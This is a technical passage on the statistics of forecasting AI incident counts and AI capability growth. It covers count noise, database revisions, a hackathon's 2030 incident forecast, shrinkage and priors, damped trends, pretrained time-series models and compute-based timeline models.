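The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, λ, so its standard deviation is √λ. This is 50% of the mean when λ is 4, but 5% when λ is 400.

Suppose a database has 4 incidents of some type in one year and 9 in the next. If the rate did not change, each of the 13 incidents was equally likely to fall in either year, like 13 tosses of a fair coin. The chance that nine or more fall in the second year is

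(715 + 286 + 78 + 13 + 1) / 2¹³ = 1,093 / 8,192 = 13%

Even a count that more than doubles can be weak evidence of a higher rate. A forecaster who would have been equally interested in a fall from 9 to 4 should double the probability to 27%.

Small counts also give poor estimates of growth. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists published reports of cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI, or probably did: 5 in 2023, 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. The count rose about fivefold from 2023 to 2024, but the 95% interval for the change in the rate runs from 2-fold to 18-fold.

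The AI Incident Database has larger counts. If its rate had not changed, a rise from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025 would have a probability of less than one in ten million. But this calculation assumes that incidents are independent, and in practice they cluster. One new tool can make hundreds of similar scams possible. Counts that vary more than a Poisson distribution allows are overdispersed, and forecasters usually model them with a negative binomial distribution, in which the rate itself varies at random:

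variance = μ + αμ²

Here μ is the mean count and √α is the typical relative variation in the rate. If α is 0.05, the rate typically varies by about 22% from year to year, and a rise as large as the one from 233 to 362 would happen about 9% of the time even if the average rate stayed the same.

Overdispersion depends on what the forecaster counts. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the variance of its data was 12 to 14 times the mean. That ratio probably describes news reports of autonomous-vehicle incidents. The paper's 75 incidents produced 565 reports, and a serious crash brings many at once. The ratio can't describe the monthly counts of incidents. Those 75 incidents were spread over 128 months, with never more than four in a month, so the variance could be at most 3.4 times the mean. No incident occurred in 57% of months,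 close to the 56% expected from a Poisson distribution with the same mean.

### Zero events, one event and rare disasters

For the most serious harms, the count so far may be zero. If each of n independent trials has a probability p of causing the event, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

Under the rule of three, 3/n is an upper 95% bound on the probability of an event per trial after n trials without one. A thousand deployments without an event are compatible with a risk of up to 0.3% per deployment, and ten years without an event are compatible with a rate of up to 0.3 events a year.

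A first event proves that the harm is possible but is little evidence of how often it will happen. After one event, the 95% interval for the expected number of events over the same period runs from 0.025 to 5.6, a 220-fold range.

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that an event is equally likely in each, and that someone would have noticed any event. If people notice only one event in ten, the bound rises from 3/n to 30/n. The rule also gives little reassurance when use is growing quickly. If use of a system doubles every year, next year's use will about equal all past use combined, so a record with no events is still compatible with up to three expected events next year, however many years it covers.

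Rare disasters can also account for much of the total harm. Suppose the share of incidents causing more than x units of harm falls in proportion to x^(−1.2). The worst 1% of incidents would then cause 46% of all harm in the long run. A database of 300 incidents would contain only about three of them, and their size would vary enormously. If the real distribution is similar, a few years without a disaster are weak evidence that average harm is low.

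A simple count ignores severity. In one incident that the AI Incident Database added in 2026, an automated name reader skipped graduates at a college ceremony. In another, an AI targeting system was reportedly involved in a deadly strike on an Iranian primary school. Each adds one to the annual total. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* rates incidents in the database on five levels of severity for each of 13 kinds of harm, so a forecaster could count only the severe ones. But that leaves fewer events, and the scale does not capture harms that build up across many events, such as job losses.

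### Past totals that keep growing

Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the database keeps revising its figures, including those for past years, so a forecaster who downloads the data twice may get different counts for the same year. Counts for 2025 also differ by source, with TechRound reporting a count of 346 by the news site Cybernews and Stanford HAI reporting 362.

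Incident counts for past years can rise a lot as older incidents are added. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* for May to July 2026 lists 148 incidents, of which 91 happened in 2026, 41 in 2025 and 12 earlier, and four have no date. Fifteen of the incidents came from a search of Kosovo's press.

If Stanford HAI finished counting before May, this batch alone raises the 2024 total from 233 to 237 and the 2025 total from 362 to 403. Growth from 2024 to 2025 is then 70% instead of 55%. Continuing each rate to 2030 gives a forecast of about 5,700 incidents for that year instead of about 3,300. The latest year usually has the most additions still to come, so estimates of recent growth tend to be too low at first.

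### A forecast of incidents in 2030

Forecasting incidents is standard practice in other safety-critical fields, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), but the analysis of AI incidents is still at an early stage. In one of the few attempts to forecast them, a team at a forecasting hackathon used the AI Incident Database to predict annual totals up to 2030.

The team fitted a Poisson regression, in which the logarithm of the expected count depends on the date. They let the growth rate change in 2021, gave recent years more weight and did not allow the forecast to fall. They estimated the 2025 total by scaling up the incidents recorded so far, using the share of the annual total that earlier years had reached by the same month. A second model divided each total among seven types of risk. Their forecast chart shows annual counts from 2015, but the model also used older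 data.

The team produced intervals by simulating many possible futures with errors in the fitted model and negative binomial variation in growth. The median forecast was 302 incidents in 2025, 438 in 2026 and 1,902 in 2030, which is growth of about 45% a year. The 90% interval for 2030 was roughly 1,250 to 2,500.

The team describe this as a 6- to 11-fold increase from 215 incidents in 2025, but their table gives 215 as the total for 2024. Compared with their forecast of 302 for 2025, the increase is 4- to 8-fold.

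They tested the model by forecasting 2022, 2023 and 2024 from earlier years only.

| Year | Forecast | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 91 | 98 |
| 2023 | 120 | 149 |
| 2024 | 204 | 215 |

The model's average error was 15.7 incidents, compared with 26.4 for a simple rule based on the last three years and their growth. But the simple rule was closer in 2022 and 2023, so the model had the lower average error only because of 2024. The team then adjusted the width of the intervals until they contained all three outcomes, which is very weak evidence of good calibration. Even intervals that contain the outcome only 37% of the time would contain three in a row about one time in twenty. The tests also covered only forecasts made one year ahead, while the main forecast extends five years ahead.

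The width of the 2030 interval depends mostly on how the forecaster models changes in growth. The table uses the team's central forecast of 1,902 throughout, and only the source of uncertainty differs.

| Source of uncertainty | 90% range for 2030 |
|---|---|
| Poisson noise only | 1,830–1,970 |
| Negative binomial, α = 0.01 | 1,590–2,230 |
| Negative binomial, α = 0.05 | 1,260–2,660 |
| Team's simulations | 1,250–2,500 |
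| Random walk with drift | 920–3,950 |

The last row uses the formula for a random walk with drift, with the growth rate estimated from the four yearly changes since 2021. The shock size, about 13% a year, comes from the team's one-year-ahead errors for 2022 to 2024 and the gap between their 2025 forecast and Stanford HAI's count. Four errors are too few for a reliable estimate, so the true range should be even wider.

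The choice of curve matters at least as much. Extending Stanford HAI's last two totals to 2030 gives about 1,000 incidents with a straight line and about 3,300 with constant percentage growth. Both forecasts are outside the team's 90% interval.

The projections in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) also depend on their assumptions. In the worst case, incidents recorded by the OECD's monitor grow exponentially to more than 2,500 a month by 2030, while in the best case, strict regulation reduces them to below their current level. The scenarios assume different policies, and the monitor's past data can't show which is more likely.

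Even the starting level in those scenarios depends on whether hazards, meaning potential dangers, are counted along with incidents. The OECD figures used there include hazards and peak at 844 a month in early 2024. Stanford HAI's chart of the same monitor includes only incidents, and its highest month is January 2026, with 435.

### Comparing the forecast with later counts

The forecast of 302 incidents for 2025 was too low, as were the forecasts for 2022 to 2024. Stanford HAI's total for 2025 is 362, which is 20% above the forecast, partly because the data differ. For 2024, Stanford HAI has 233 incidents and the hackathon team had 215. Scaling down the 2025 total by the same proportion gives about 334, still 11% above the forecast. The team's trend of 45% growth a year was not unusual, since Booth (2026) reports about 50% a year from 2022 to 2024.

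The errors may be larger for individual types of incident. For 2025, the team forecast 76 incidents of malicious use and 64 of misinformation, a total of 140, but Cybernews found 179 involving deepfakes alone. The categories do not match exactly, but MIT's incident tracker also shows a sharp rise since 2022 in incidents involving tools that generate images, voices or video. These now make up about half of all reported incidents, so the total depends heavily on whether they keep increasing.

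It is too early to judge the forecast of 438 incidents for 2026. The AI Incident Database numbers incidents in the order it adds them. Atherton's February roundup ended at incident 1361, and by mid-November the database's home page listed incident 1828. The database had therefore added 467 incidents since the end of January, but many of them happened before 2026. If the share from 2026 was the same as in the May-to-July batch, the database had about 290 incidents from 2026 by mid-November. If all the added incidents were from 2026, it would have had at least 467. The data are compatible with 438 incidents, but also with no growth since 2025.

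Additions to the database have sped up, from about 36 a month between November 2025 and April 2026 to 49 a month from May to July and about 60 a month since then. This could reflect more harm, more reporting or more work by editors. The hackathon team notes that one person had compiled about half of the database's reports, so a change in that person's available time could alter the whole series.

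### Exposure, harm per use and reporting

The number of reported incidents is the product of three quantities:

reported incidents = exposure × harm per use × chance of being reported

The number of reported incidents is the product of exposure (the amount of use that could lead to harm), harm per use, and the chance that a harm is reported. That number rose from 233 to 362, a factor of 1.55. Assuming the chance of reporting stayed the same, harm per use fell by almost half if use tripled, but rose by about 30% if use grew by only 20%. These cases can't be distinguished from the annual totals alone.

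The chance that an AI incident is reported can change for reasons unrelated to harm. The OECD observes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

Most incidents inside AI companies never reach public counts. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relays an Axios report of at least tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents, most of which are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. If the database had listed 1% of them separately, it would have gained hundreds of entries, perhaps as many as it gained in all of 2025.

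*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for separating exposure from harm per use. The analyst first defines a question with four parts, called SORT: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count and the timeframe. The analyst then estimates exposure and total harm in two periods, using direct measurements if possible, otherwise indirect data, and expert judgment as a last resort. If even experts can't agree on the order of magnitude, the analyst gives no estimate.

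A harm's classification depends on the trends in exposure and harm per use. When exposure is growing, a harm is "escalating" if harm per use is rising and "mitigating" if it is falling. When exposure is shrinking, a harm is "concentrating" if harm per use is rising and "receding" if it is falling. If either trend is too uncertain, the harm is "unclassifiable".

Their main example concerns conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. The harmful event is a response that encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it.

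| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations of this kind | 4 million | 12 million | ×3 |
| Harmful responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | ×1.7 |
| Harmful responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | ×0.56 |

Total harm increased, but each conversation became less likely to go badly, so the classification is "mitigating". After allowing for rough uncertainty in each estimate, Mengesha and colleagues give this classification a 59% probability, with 10% for "escalating" and 32% for "unclassifiable".

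The fall in harm per conversation rests on little independent evidence. OpenAI published figures on how often its models gave undesired answers in difficult conversations about self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues used these figures to estimate a rate of 60% until July 2025, falling to 8% by the last quarter, and applied it to all chatbots. They multiplied this rate by the estimated number of conversations to get total harm, so dividing total harm by conversations largely gives back the same rate. The trend therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI's tests of its own models. If other chatbots improved less, harm per conversation fell less than the table shows.

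The AI Incident Database would have been a poor substitute. It had two individual cases matching the question in 2024 and six in 2025. If the rate had been constant, six or more of the eight cases would have fallen in 2025 about 14% of the time. The trend in the estimated number of people harmed was even less reliable. An AI program estimated two people for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025, because two of the 2025 entries summarised harm to large groups.

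The method works less well for deliberate harm, because attackers do not report their attempts, and failed attacks usually go unrecorded. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify cyberattacks or deepfake scams. Comparing two periods also hides changes within them, such as a sudden rise followed by a fall.

### Checking the database against mandatory reports

California's autonomous-vehicle rules provide a rare way to test the incident data. Companies testing these vehicles on public roads must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared 85 months of these collision reports with the autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database for the same period.

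The monthly counts were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12. Allowing for reporting delays raised it to at most 0.20. The researchers then used the same rules to assign each month in each series to one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", based on the level and recent trend of the counts. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, while chance alone would produce a match in 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement:

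κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Part of this disagreement was unavoidable because the database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, and the rules put those months in a phase that never occurred in the California data. Leaving those months out raises kappa only to roughly 0.15.

Low counts also limit the correlation possible in any such comparison. If California averaged ten collisions a month, with a standard deviation of five, and the database recorded a random 6% of them, the correlation between the two series would be only about 0.37. The actual correlation was lower, probably because press coverage is selective and the database also includes incidents outside California and some involving Tesla's driver-assistance system.

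Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can do better by reading the incident reports. They identified Cruise's arrival in California in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023 from the reports, and these events matched important changes in the collision data. But they also analysed the collision data in the same study, so this is not a blind test of expert judgment.

### The deepfake changepoint

No mandatory record exists for deepfakes, so Abraham and colleagues built a proxy for exposure. They counted the stars on eight software projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users give stars to projects they like. Each star's weight halved every two years. They then fitted a negative binomial model to 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025, adjusting for this proxy and for Google searches for "deepfake".

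An algorithm that looks for lasting shifts found one in March 2022, although the raw counts did not surge until 2023. The adjusted level then stayed above its earlier range for all 43 remaining months. The result held under different assumptions about how quickly the weight given to stars declines and how much overdispersion there is, and under different settings of the algorithm.

Those checks can't show whether GitHub stars are a good measure of exposure. Many people who make deepfakes use commercial apps and never visit GitHub. The weighting can also raise the incident rate when the number of incidents hasn't changed. In a year with no new stars, measured exposure falls by 29%, so the same number of incidents gives a 41% higher rate. The early date may be right, but no independent data can confirm it, and the same general approach failed in the one case where such data existed.

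### What a known denominator would add

A forecaster with a reliable measure of use can predict the incident rate and multiply it by expected use. Suppose a fleet has 20 collisions in 5 million miles, or four per million miles. If it will drive 10 million miles next year at the same level of safety, the forecast is 40 collisions, with a 95% prediction interval of roughly 18 to 62. A doubling to 40 collisions would therefore not be a sign of greater danger.

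Dividing incident counts by a measure of use, such as miles driven, does not remove the noise. Between December 2020 and November 2024, autonomous-vehicle incidents in the database fell relative to miles driven in California. Abraham and colleagues conclude that growth in driving, not rising risk, explains the number of incidents. But random variation alone would produce a trend at least as strong as the observed one about 27% of the time, so the data are also compatible with no change in the rate.

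Mandatory reporting would make incidents more likely to be reported and keep that likelihood more stable, and a legal deadline would reduce late additions. The press took an average of 170 days to report an autonomous-vehicle incident, while California's limit is ten days. Mandatory reporting would also make the rule of three more useful, because a month without reports would be better evidence that no incidents had occurred.

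Existing AI laws will not provide such a series for most harms. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, but the reports go to different authorities, none of which has to combine or publish them. California's frontier AI law and New York's, which takes effect in 2027, cover only a handful of developers and the most serious events, and neither requires public disclosure.

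## What information from outside the series improves the forecast?

Miles driven help forecast collisions because they contain information that past collision counts lack. A forecaster with a short series can also use similar series, general knowledge of growth rates, other forecasting methods or the causes of the trend. Using these makes a forecast less sensitive to noise, but it adds bias if the outside information doesn't fit the series.

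### Pooling growth rates across series

Suppose a forecaster has many short series of the same kind. Each has its own growth rate, and these rates vary around a common average μ with standard deviation τ. In one of the series, m past changes with noise σ have an average of d̂. The best weighted average of d̂ and μ is

w × d̂ + (1 − w) × μ, where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/m)

Shrinkage pulls each series' estimated growth rate towards a common value. The pull is strong when the series is short or noisy, and weak when growth rates differ widely between series.

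Take an AI capability measure with only six quarterly changes, which average 1.0 doublings with noise of 0.5. Comparable measures average 0.6 doublings a quarter, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Then σ²/m is 0.25/6, or 0.042, and

w = 0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.042) = 0.35

The pooled growth rate is 0.35 × 1.0 + 0.65 × 0.6, or 0.74 doublings a quarter. Pooling lengthens the doubling time from 91 to 123 days and lowers the growth forecast for the next year from 16-fold to about 8-fold. The typical error in the growth rate falls from 0.20 to 0.12 doublings a quarter. Using 0.6 and ignoring the six changes would give an error of 0.15.

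In practice the forecaster also has to estimate μ and τ. The variance of the estimated growth rates includes sampling noise, so the usual method subtracts σ²/m from it to estimate τ². With only five series like the one above, this estimate would be zero or negative about 37% of the time, and the forecaster would wrongly conclude that all five grow at the same rate.

AI benchmarks are also poor candidates for pooling because they measure the same AI models, so an unusually good model raises all of them. If the errors in five benchmarks' growth rates have a correlation of 0.8, their average carries only about as much information as 1.2 independent series. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates the same models' time horizons from a different set of machine-learning problems. It can help reveal errors in METR's tasks, but it can't show how progress would have gone if companies had trained different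 models. Its levels also aren't directly comparable with METR's, because a language model estimated how long the tasks take humans.

*Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) tested a neural version of pooling on 110 monthly components of the German consumer price index. The model did about as well as automatic ARIMA and exponential smoothing when it forecast each component alone, but had lower errors than both methods on most components when it forecast related components together, at both 3 and 12 months ahead. Across 100 varied tasks, joint forecasting raised the model's average improvement over a forecast that repeats the last seasonal cycle by 4.1 percentage points. Part of that gain came from outside variables such as weather and promotions, so it overstates the value of pooling alone.

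### Priors on growth rates and curve shapes

A forecaster without comparable series can choose μ and τ by judgment. These values define a Bayesian prior, a probability distribution for the growth rate that the forecaster sets before looking at the data. The shrinkage formula then gives the updated estimate.

Suppose quarterly changes with noise of 0.5 doublings imply growth of 2.8 doublings a year. One forecaster expected 1.8 a year, about the historical growth rate of computing power used for AI. Another expected 3.8, believing that AI is speeding up AI research. Both priors have a standard deviation of 0.5. The table shows their one-year-ahead forecasts for a model that now has a five-hour time horizon.

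| Changes observed | Slow prior | Fast prior |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 21 hours | 58 hours |
| 24 | 26 hours | 46 hours |
| 96 | 32 hours | 38 hours |

The data alone would give a forecast of 35 hours. With six changes, the prior has nearly 75% of the weight, so the two forecasts differ by a factor of 2.7. It would take decades of quarterly data for them to agree.

Priors on the shape of the curve matter even more at long range. In the earlier example, where each doubling takes q times as long as the one before, data from a dozen models give an estimate of q with a standard error of about 0.055. Suppose that estimate is 0.945, which implies acceleration. If a forecaster's prior for q is centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.02, their updated estimate is 0.994. A second forecaster, whose prior has the same standard deviation but is centred on 0.92, gets 0.923. If the next doubling takes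 four months, the first forecaster expects a time horizon of about 80 working years in 57 months, and the second expects it in 36. Nearly all of that difference comes from their priors.

Cotra's forecast from January 2026 is a small test of updating a prior with a new measurement. Its median time horizon for the end of the year was 24 hours, and its 20th-to-80th percentile range implies a standard deviation of about 0.84 doublings. A month later, after Claude Opus 4.6 was estimated at 12 hours, Cotra wrote that the software forecasts already felt "much too conservative". Extending the long-run trend from 12 hours gives nearly 40 hours by the end of the year, but the standard error of the 12-hour estimate was about 0.93 doublings. Weighting the two forecasts by their precision gives about 30 hours. METR's figure in November was 27 hours, with six weeks left in the year, so the noisy February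 result justified a modest upward revision, though one outcome can't show that the prior was well chosen.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Averaging several forecasts can reduce error without any outside data, because their errors partly cancel. Better forecasts should in theory get more weight, but in a short series the forecaster has to estimate the weights from a handful of past errors.

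Suppose two unbiased forecasts have error variances of 1 and 1.44, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors. The best weights are 68% and 32%, which give a combined variance of 0.87. Equal weights give 0.91, so they lose very little. If the forecaster estimates the weights from n past errors by least squares, the expected squared error is

0.87 × (1 + 1/(n − 2))

A rolling test on a series of twelve points yields about six past errors. When the weights are estimated from six errors, the result is 1.09, which is worse than using equal weights or the better forecast alone. Estimated weights start to outperform equal weights only at about 25 past errors.

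*A More Realistic Evaluation of Cross-Frequency Transfer Learning and Foundation Forecasting Models* (Olivares, Wolff and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic ARIMA with an equal-weight average of ARIMA and three other classical methods. The average's error was 4% to 12% lower than ARIMA's on yearly series from three M-competitions, but 6% higher on yearly tourism data. The comparison supports averaging methods rather than relying on one, though it did not include an average with estimated weights.

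An average of forecasts also becomes less accurate when one of them is badly wrong. In simulations by Ebrahim and El-Kotory, an equal-weight average of three classical methods did worse overall than ARIMA, one of the three. Another of the three, Theta, made very large errors on series whose seasonal pattern drifted. The mean absolute error of an average can't exceed the mean of its members' errors, but it can easily exceed the best member's error.

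The same thing happens with METR's three growth rates from January 2026. Averaging the logarithms of the three forecasts gives a combined forecast of 30 hours for 30 September 2026 and 39 hours for 20 November, compared with the reported 27. The combined forecast is off by 0.15 doublings for the first date and 0.54 for the second, while the individual forecasts are off by an average of 0.65 and 0.88. The forecast from models since 2023 was closer than the combined forecast on both dates, but a forecaster in January had no reliable way to know that it would be.

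### Damped trends

A damped trend continues recent growth but reduces it by a constant proportion at each step. If the latest slope is b and the damping factor is δ, the forecast h steps ahead is

last level + b × (δ + δ² + … + δʰ)

With δ = 0.9, a damped trend grows by 3.1 times the slope over the next four steps, compared with 4 times without damping. Its total future growth can never exceed 9 times the slope, so the forecast has a ceiling. Damping is in effect a prior that growth will slow, and it adds at most one parameter.

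Damping has a good record on business and economic data, and on the M4 yearly series it cut the error of smoothing from 16.4% to 15.2%. Its record on AI data is much shorter. A damped forecast that starts from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, with a 131-day doubling time and a quarterly δ of 0.9, gives 20 hours for 30 September 2026 and 23 hours for 20 November, compared with 28 and 36 hours without damping. The reported 27 hours is close to the undamped forecast if the model came out in September, and between the damped and undamped forecasts if it came out in November.

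The choice of damping matters far more in longer forecasts. With δ = 0.9, a five-hour time horizon would never grow beyond about 390 hours. Nothing in METR's data supports that limit, so this damping is reasonable for a one-year forecast but hard to defend for a ten-year one.

### Pretrained forecasting models

Pretrained time-series models are neural networks that learn from a large collection of series and then forecast a new one without fitting any parameters to it. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) calls this zero-shot forecasting. It appeals to forecasters with short series, which contain too little data to estimate a model. The network's training supplies something like a prior, although nobody can write it down or easily inspect it.

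The models differ in how they represent a series. Amazon's original Chronos turned values into tokens and predicted them as a language model predicts words. Google's TimesFM-3 divides a series into patches of 32 time points, so METR's series of eleven frontier models would fill about a third of one patch. *From Tables to Time* (Hoo, Müller and Salinas, 2025) describes TabPFN-TS, which treats forecasting as a table with one row per time step. It adds columns that describe the date, then uses a network trained on artificial tables to fill in the future values.

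Olivares and colleagues' results on yearly series allow a comparison with classical methods. Errors in the table are scaled so that repeating the last value has an error of 1. The retrained version of Chronos-Bolt, a faster successor to Chronos, was trained only on retail and artificial data, which can't have included the test series.

| Yearly series | ARIMA | Average of four classical methods | Chronos-Bolt, as released | Chronos-Bolt, retrained | TimesFM |
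|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| M3 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| M4 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Tourism | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.92 |

TimesFM beat the classical average only on M4, which was part of its training data, as one would expect if it had partly memorised the answers. Chronos-Bolt was also trained on M4, but it beat the average on M3 and tourism as well. The version retrained on retail sales lost to the average on three of the four sets. Overlap between training and test data may have helped the released version, or retail sales may just be poor training data for forecasting yearly economic series.

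Olivares and colleagues conclude that classical methods remain more accurate, but their yearly results are mixed. PatchTST, a smaller network trained on the same retail and artificial data, had a lower error than the classical average on all four sets. On a second measure, which scores the whole predicted distribution, it did better on two.

Testing on simulated series removes the risk that a model saw the test data during training. Ebrahim and El-Kotory simulated nine processes at four series lengths. TimesFM-3's error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method, while every classical method's error reached at least 2.2 times the best method's in some case. Four other pretrained models had worst-case ratios between 2.2 and 3.1, so this reliability was specific to TimesFM-3. TimesFM-3 also had limits that matter for forecasting AI trends. On a process that had levelled off, the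 three pretrained models tested at 25 to 48 steps ahead forecast a decline that did not occur. On series where 70% of values were zero, as in counts of rare incidents, TimesFM-3 did no better than using the distribution of past values as the forecast.

The shortest simulated series had 24 points. *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (Jerome and Simon, 2026) tested 30 real datasets, the shortest with 44 quarterly values. Pretrained models beat all four classical methods on 16 of them, regardless of how much of the history the classical methods were fitted to. Further training on the target series made forecasts of short series up to 52% worse. Jerome and Simon's main rule is to use a pretrained model when the series is seasonal and has fewer than 700 training observations. AI capability has no obvious season, and their study had no yearly data.

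### How much does training overlap matter?

Overlap between training and test data is common. Ebrahim and El-Kotory cite *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), which found that only about 6% of 401 test datasets appeared in none of 22 models' training data. Even a 0.1% overlap could change the average percentage error by 8 to 29 points.

Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, found a much smaller effect with rain gauge data. They confirmed value by value that 299 windows of daily rainfall were in Chronos's training files, then compared them with windows from nearby gauges that were not. Chronos did slightly worse on the gauges it had trained on. After adjusting for how hard each window was to forecast, they estimated that the advantage from overlap was no more than about 5% to 6%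 of the model's loss.

A second experiment helps explain the low figure. When Yang and colleagues planted exact copies of series in training data, most models needed 8 to 80 exposures to a copy before they forecast it noticeably better, and one never did. In Chronos's original training, each day of rainfall appeared about once. A small yearly dataset that is repeated often could have a larger effect, and Yang and colleagues don't claim overlap is harmless in general.

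Overlap doesn't account for all of the pretrained models' success either. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports results on the 100 tasks that Ansari and colleagues used. Chronos-2, which had no overlap, improved on the seasonal baseline by 35.5%. A new version of TabPFN-TS trained only on artificial data improved on it by 30.6%, about the same as TimesFM-2.5 (30.2%), which had overlap on 10% of tasks.

For AI trends, unfamiliar data may be a bigger problem than overlap. *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues, 2025) found that zero-shot accuracy depends heavily on the domains a model has trained on. Few series in any domain grow sevenfold a year. *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (2026) notes a reported weakness of TabPFN-TS in recognising linear and exponential trends, which a forecaster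 would need it to recognise here. A simpler model, such as a random walk with drift, is at least easy to check.

### Forecasting from compute instead of dates

A forecaster can also try to predict capability from its causes. The leading candidate is compute, the amount of calculation that companies use to train models and run experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that the time horizon H depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. In terms of logarithmic growth rates,

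growth of H = e × (growth of training compute + growth of efficiency)

where e is the percentage increase in H from 1% more effective compute. They also assume that algorithms improve through experiments and that compute, not researchers' labour, limits the number of experiments. Efficiency then grows in proportion to experimental compute. If training and experiments keep constant shares of the total, the equation reduces to

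growth of H = c × growth of total compute

Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore turn a 196-day doubling time into 392 days.

Whitfill and colleagues estimated c from OpenAI's past compute and time horizons, then applied it to the company's spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. On this forecast, models would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80% reliability the delay would be seven years, because more of the growth would fall in the slow period.

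The past trend is weak evidence that compute causes the growth. Any two quantities that grow exponentially are proportional on a logarithmic scale, so the data would look much the same if something else drove both. Whitfill and colleagues therefore compared models of different sizes within each of two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to hold algorithms constant. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks. But the relationship flattened for the largest models, and most of the time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks.

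The value of c has probably changed since then. *METR Time Horizons* notes that compute and time horizons had both grown three- to fourfold a year, but that from 2024 time horizons grew about tenfold a year, although compute costs did not grow any faster. That raises c from about 1 to about 1.8. If the jump was temporary, a forecast that uses 1.8 will be far too high.

Even a forecaster who knows c exactly must still predict compute. Suppose c is 1 and the current time horizon is five hours. If compute doubles every year, the time horizon in four years will be 80 hours. If compute grows fivefold a year, the time horizon will be 3,125 hours. The forecast therefore depends on spending, chip production and power supply. Using compute can still help, because companies plan data centres years ahead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt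 and colleagues (2026), counts compute trends among the inputs with real predictive value because they follow from hardware economics.

### When does reinforcement learning run out of room?

*METR Time Horizons* expects a slowdown from reinforcement learning, and the timing depends on how large a share of compute this training already uses, which is harder to observe than total compute. If total compute grows 3.5-fold a year and compute for reinforcement learning grows tenfold, that share multiplies by almost 2.9 each year. A starting share of 1% would reach 67% after four years, while a starting share of 5% would reach 41% after two years and pass 100% during the third.

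That difference in the starting share moves the slowdown by about a year and a half. Outsiders rarely know the share, so the argument gives a good reason to expect slower growth but only a rough date. A low starting share or some other source of growth could explain the lack of a slowdown by November 2026.

### METR's simplified timelines model

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) leaves out time horizons altogether, on the grounds that they are too poorly defined to show whether growth is accelerating. The model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. It describes a loop in which better AI automates more research and faster research produces better AI. If S is the efficiency of AI software, it grows at the rate

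(L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

Here L is human research labour, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so automating half of them doubles the labour for each one left. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find. The share f follows a logistic curve in the logarithm of C × S.

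The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032. That date depends most on β and on how much effective compute it takes to automate more tasks. METR's range for the compute requirement implies that going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. At the model's starting growth rates, about 13-fold a year for software and compute together, going from 50% to 99% would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years, without counting any speed-up from automation. The date also depends on the forecast for compute, which the model assumes will grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards.

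METR describes the simplified model's parameter ranges as "basically educated guesses" and says that testing the model on data from before 2026 is probably not feasible, because AI had automated little research before 2025. The model makes its assumptions about the causes of progress explicit, but they are almost impossible to check for now. Forecasters can test a trend line on past data, although it doesn't explain why progress happens.

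### Is there a reference class for AI?

Pooling and priors require a reference class, a set of cases similar enough for their history to apply. The main objection to using them for AI is that no such class exists. AI time horizons double about 2.8 times a year, while the cost of DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in Farmer and Lafond's data, halved only about 1.2 times a year. AI may also speed up its own development, unlike technologies such as solar modules. Forecasts of advanced AI can't easily serve as a reference class either, because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, too few have been resolved for calibration.

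Data on other technologies suggest that a reference class need not share AI's growth rate. Transistors, milk and DNA sequencing have little in common, and their costs fell at very different speeds. But when Farmer and Lafond divided each technology's forecast errors by its own past noise, one formula with one shared autocorrelation value described them all. On this view, a forecaster should estimate AI's growth rate from AI data and borrow only the relationship between past noise and future error from other technologies. The main effect is a wider forecast interval.

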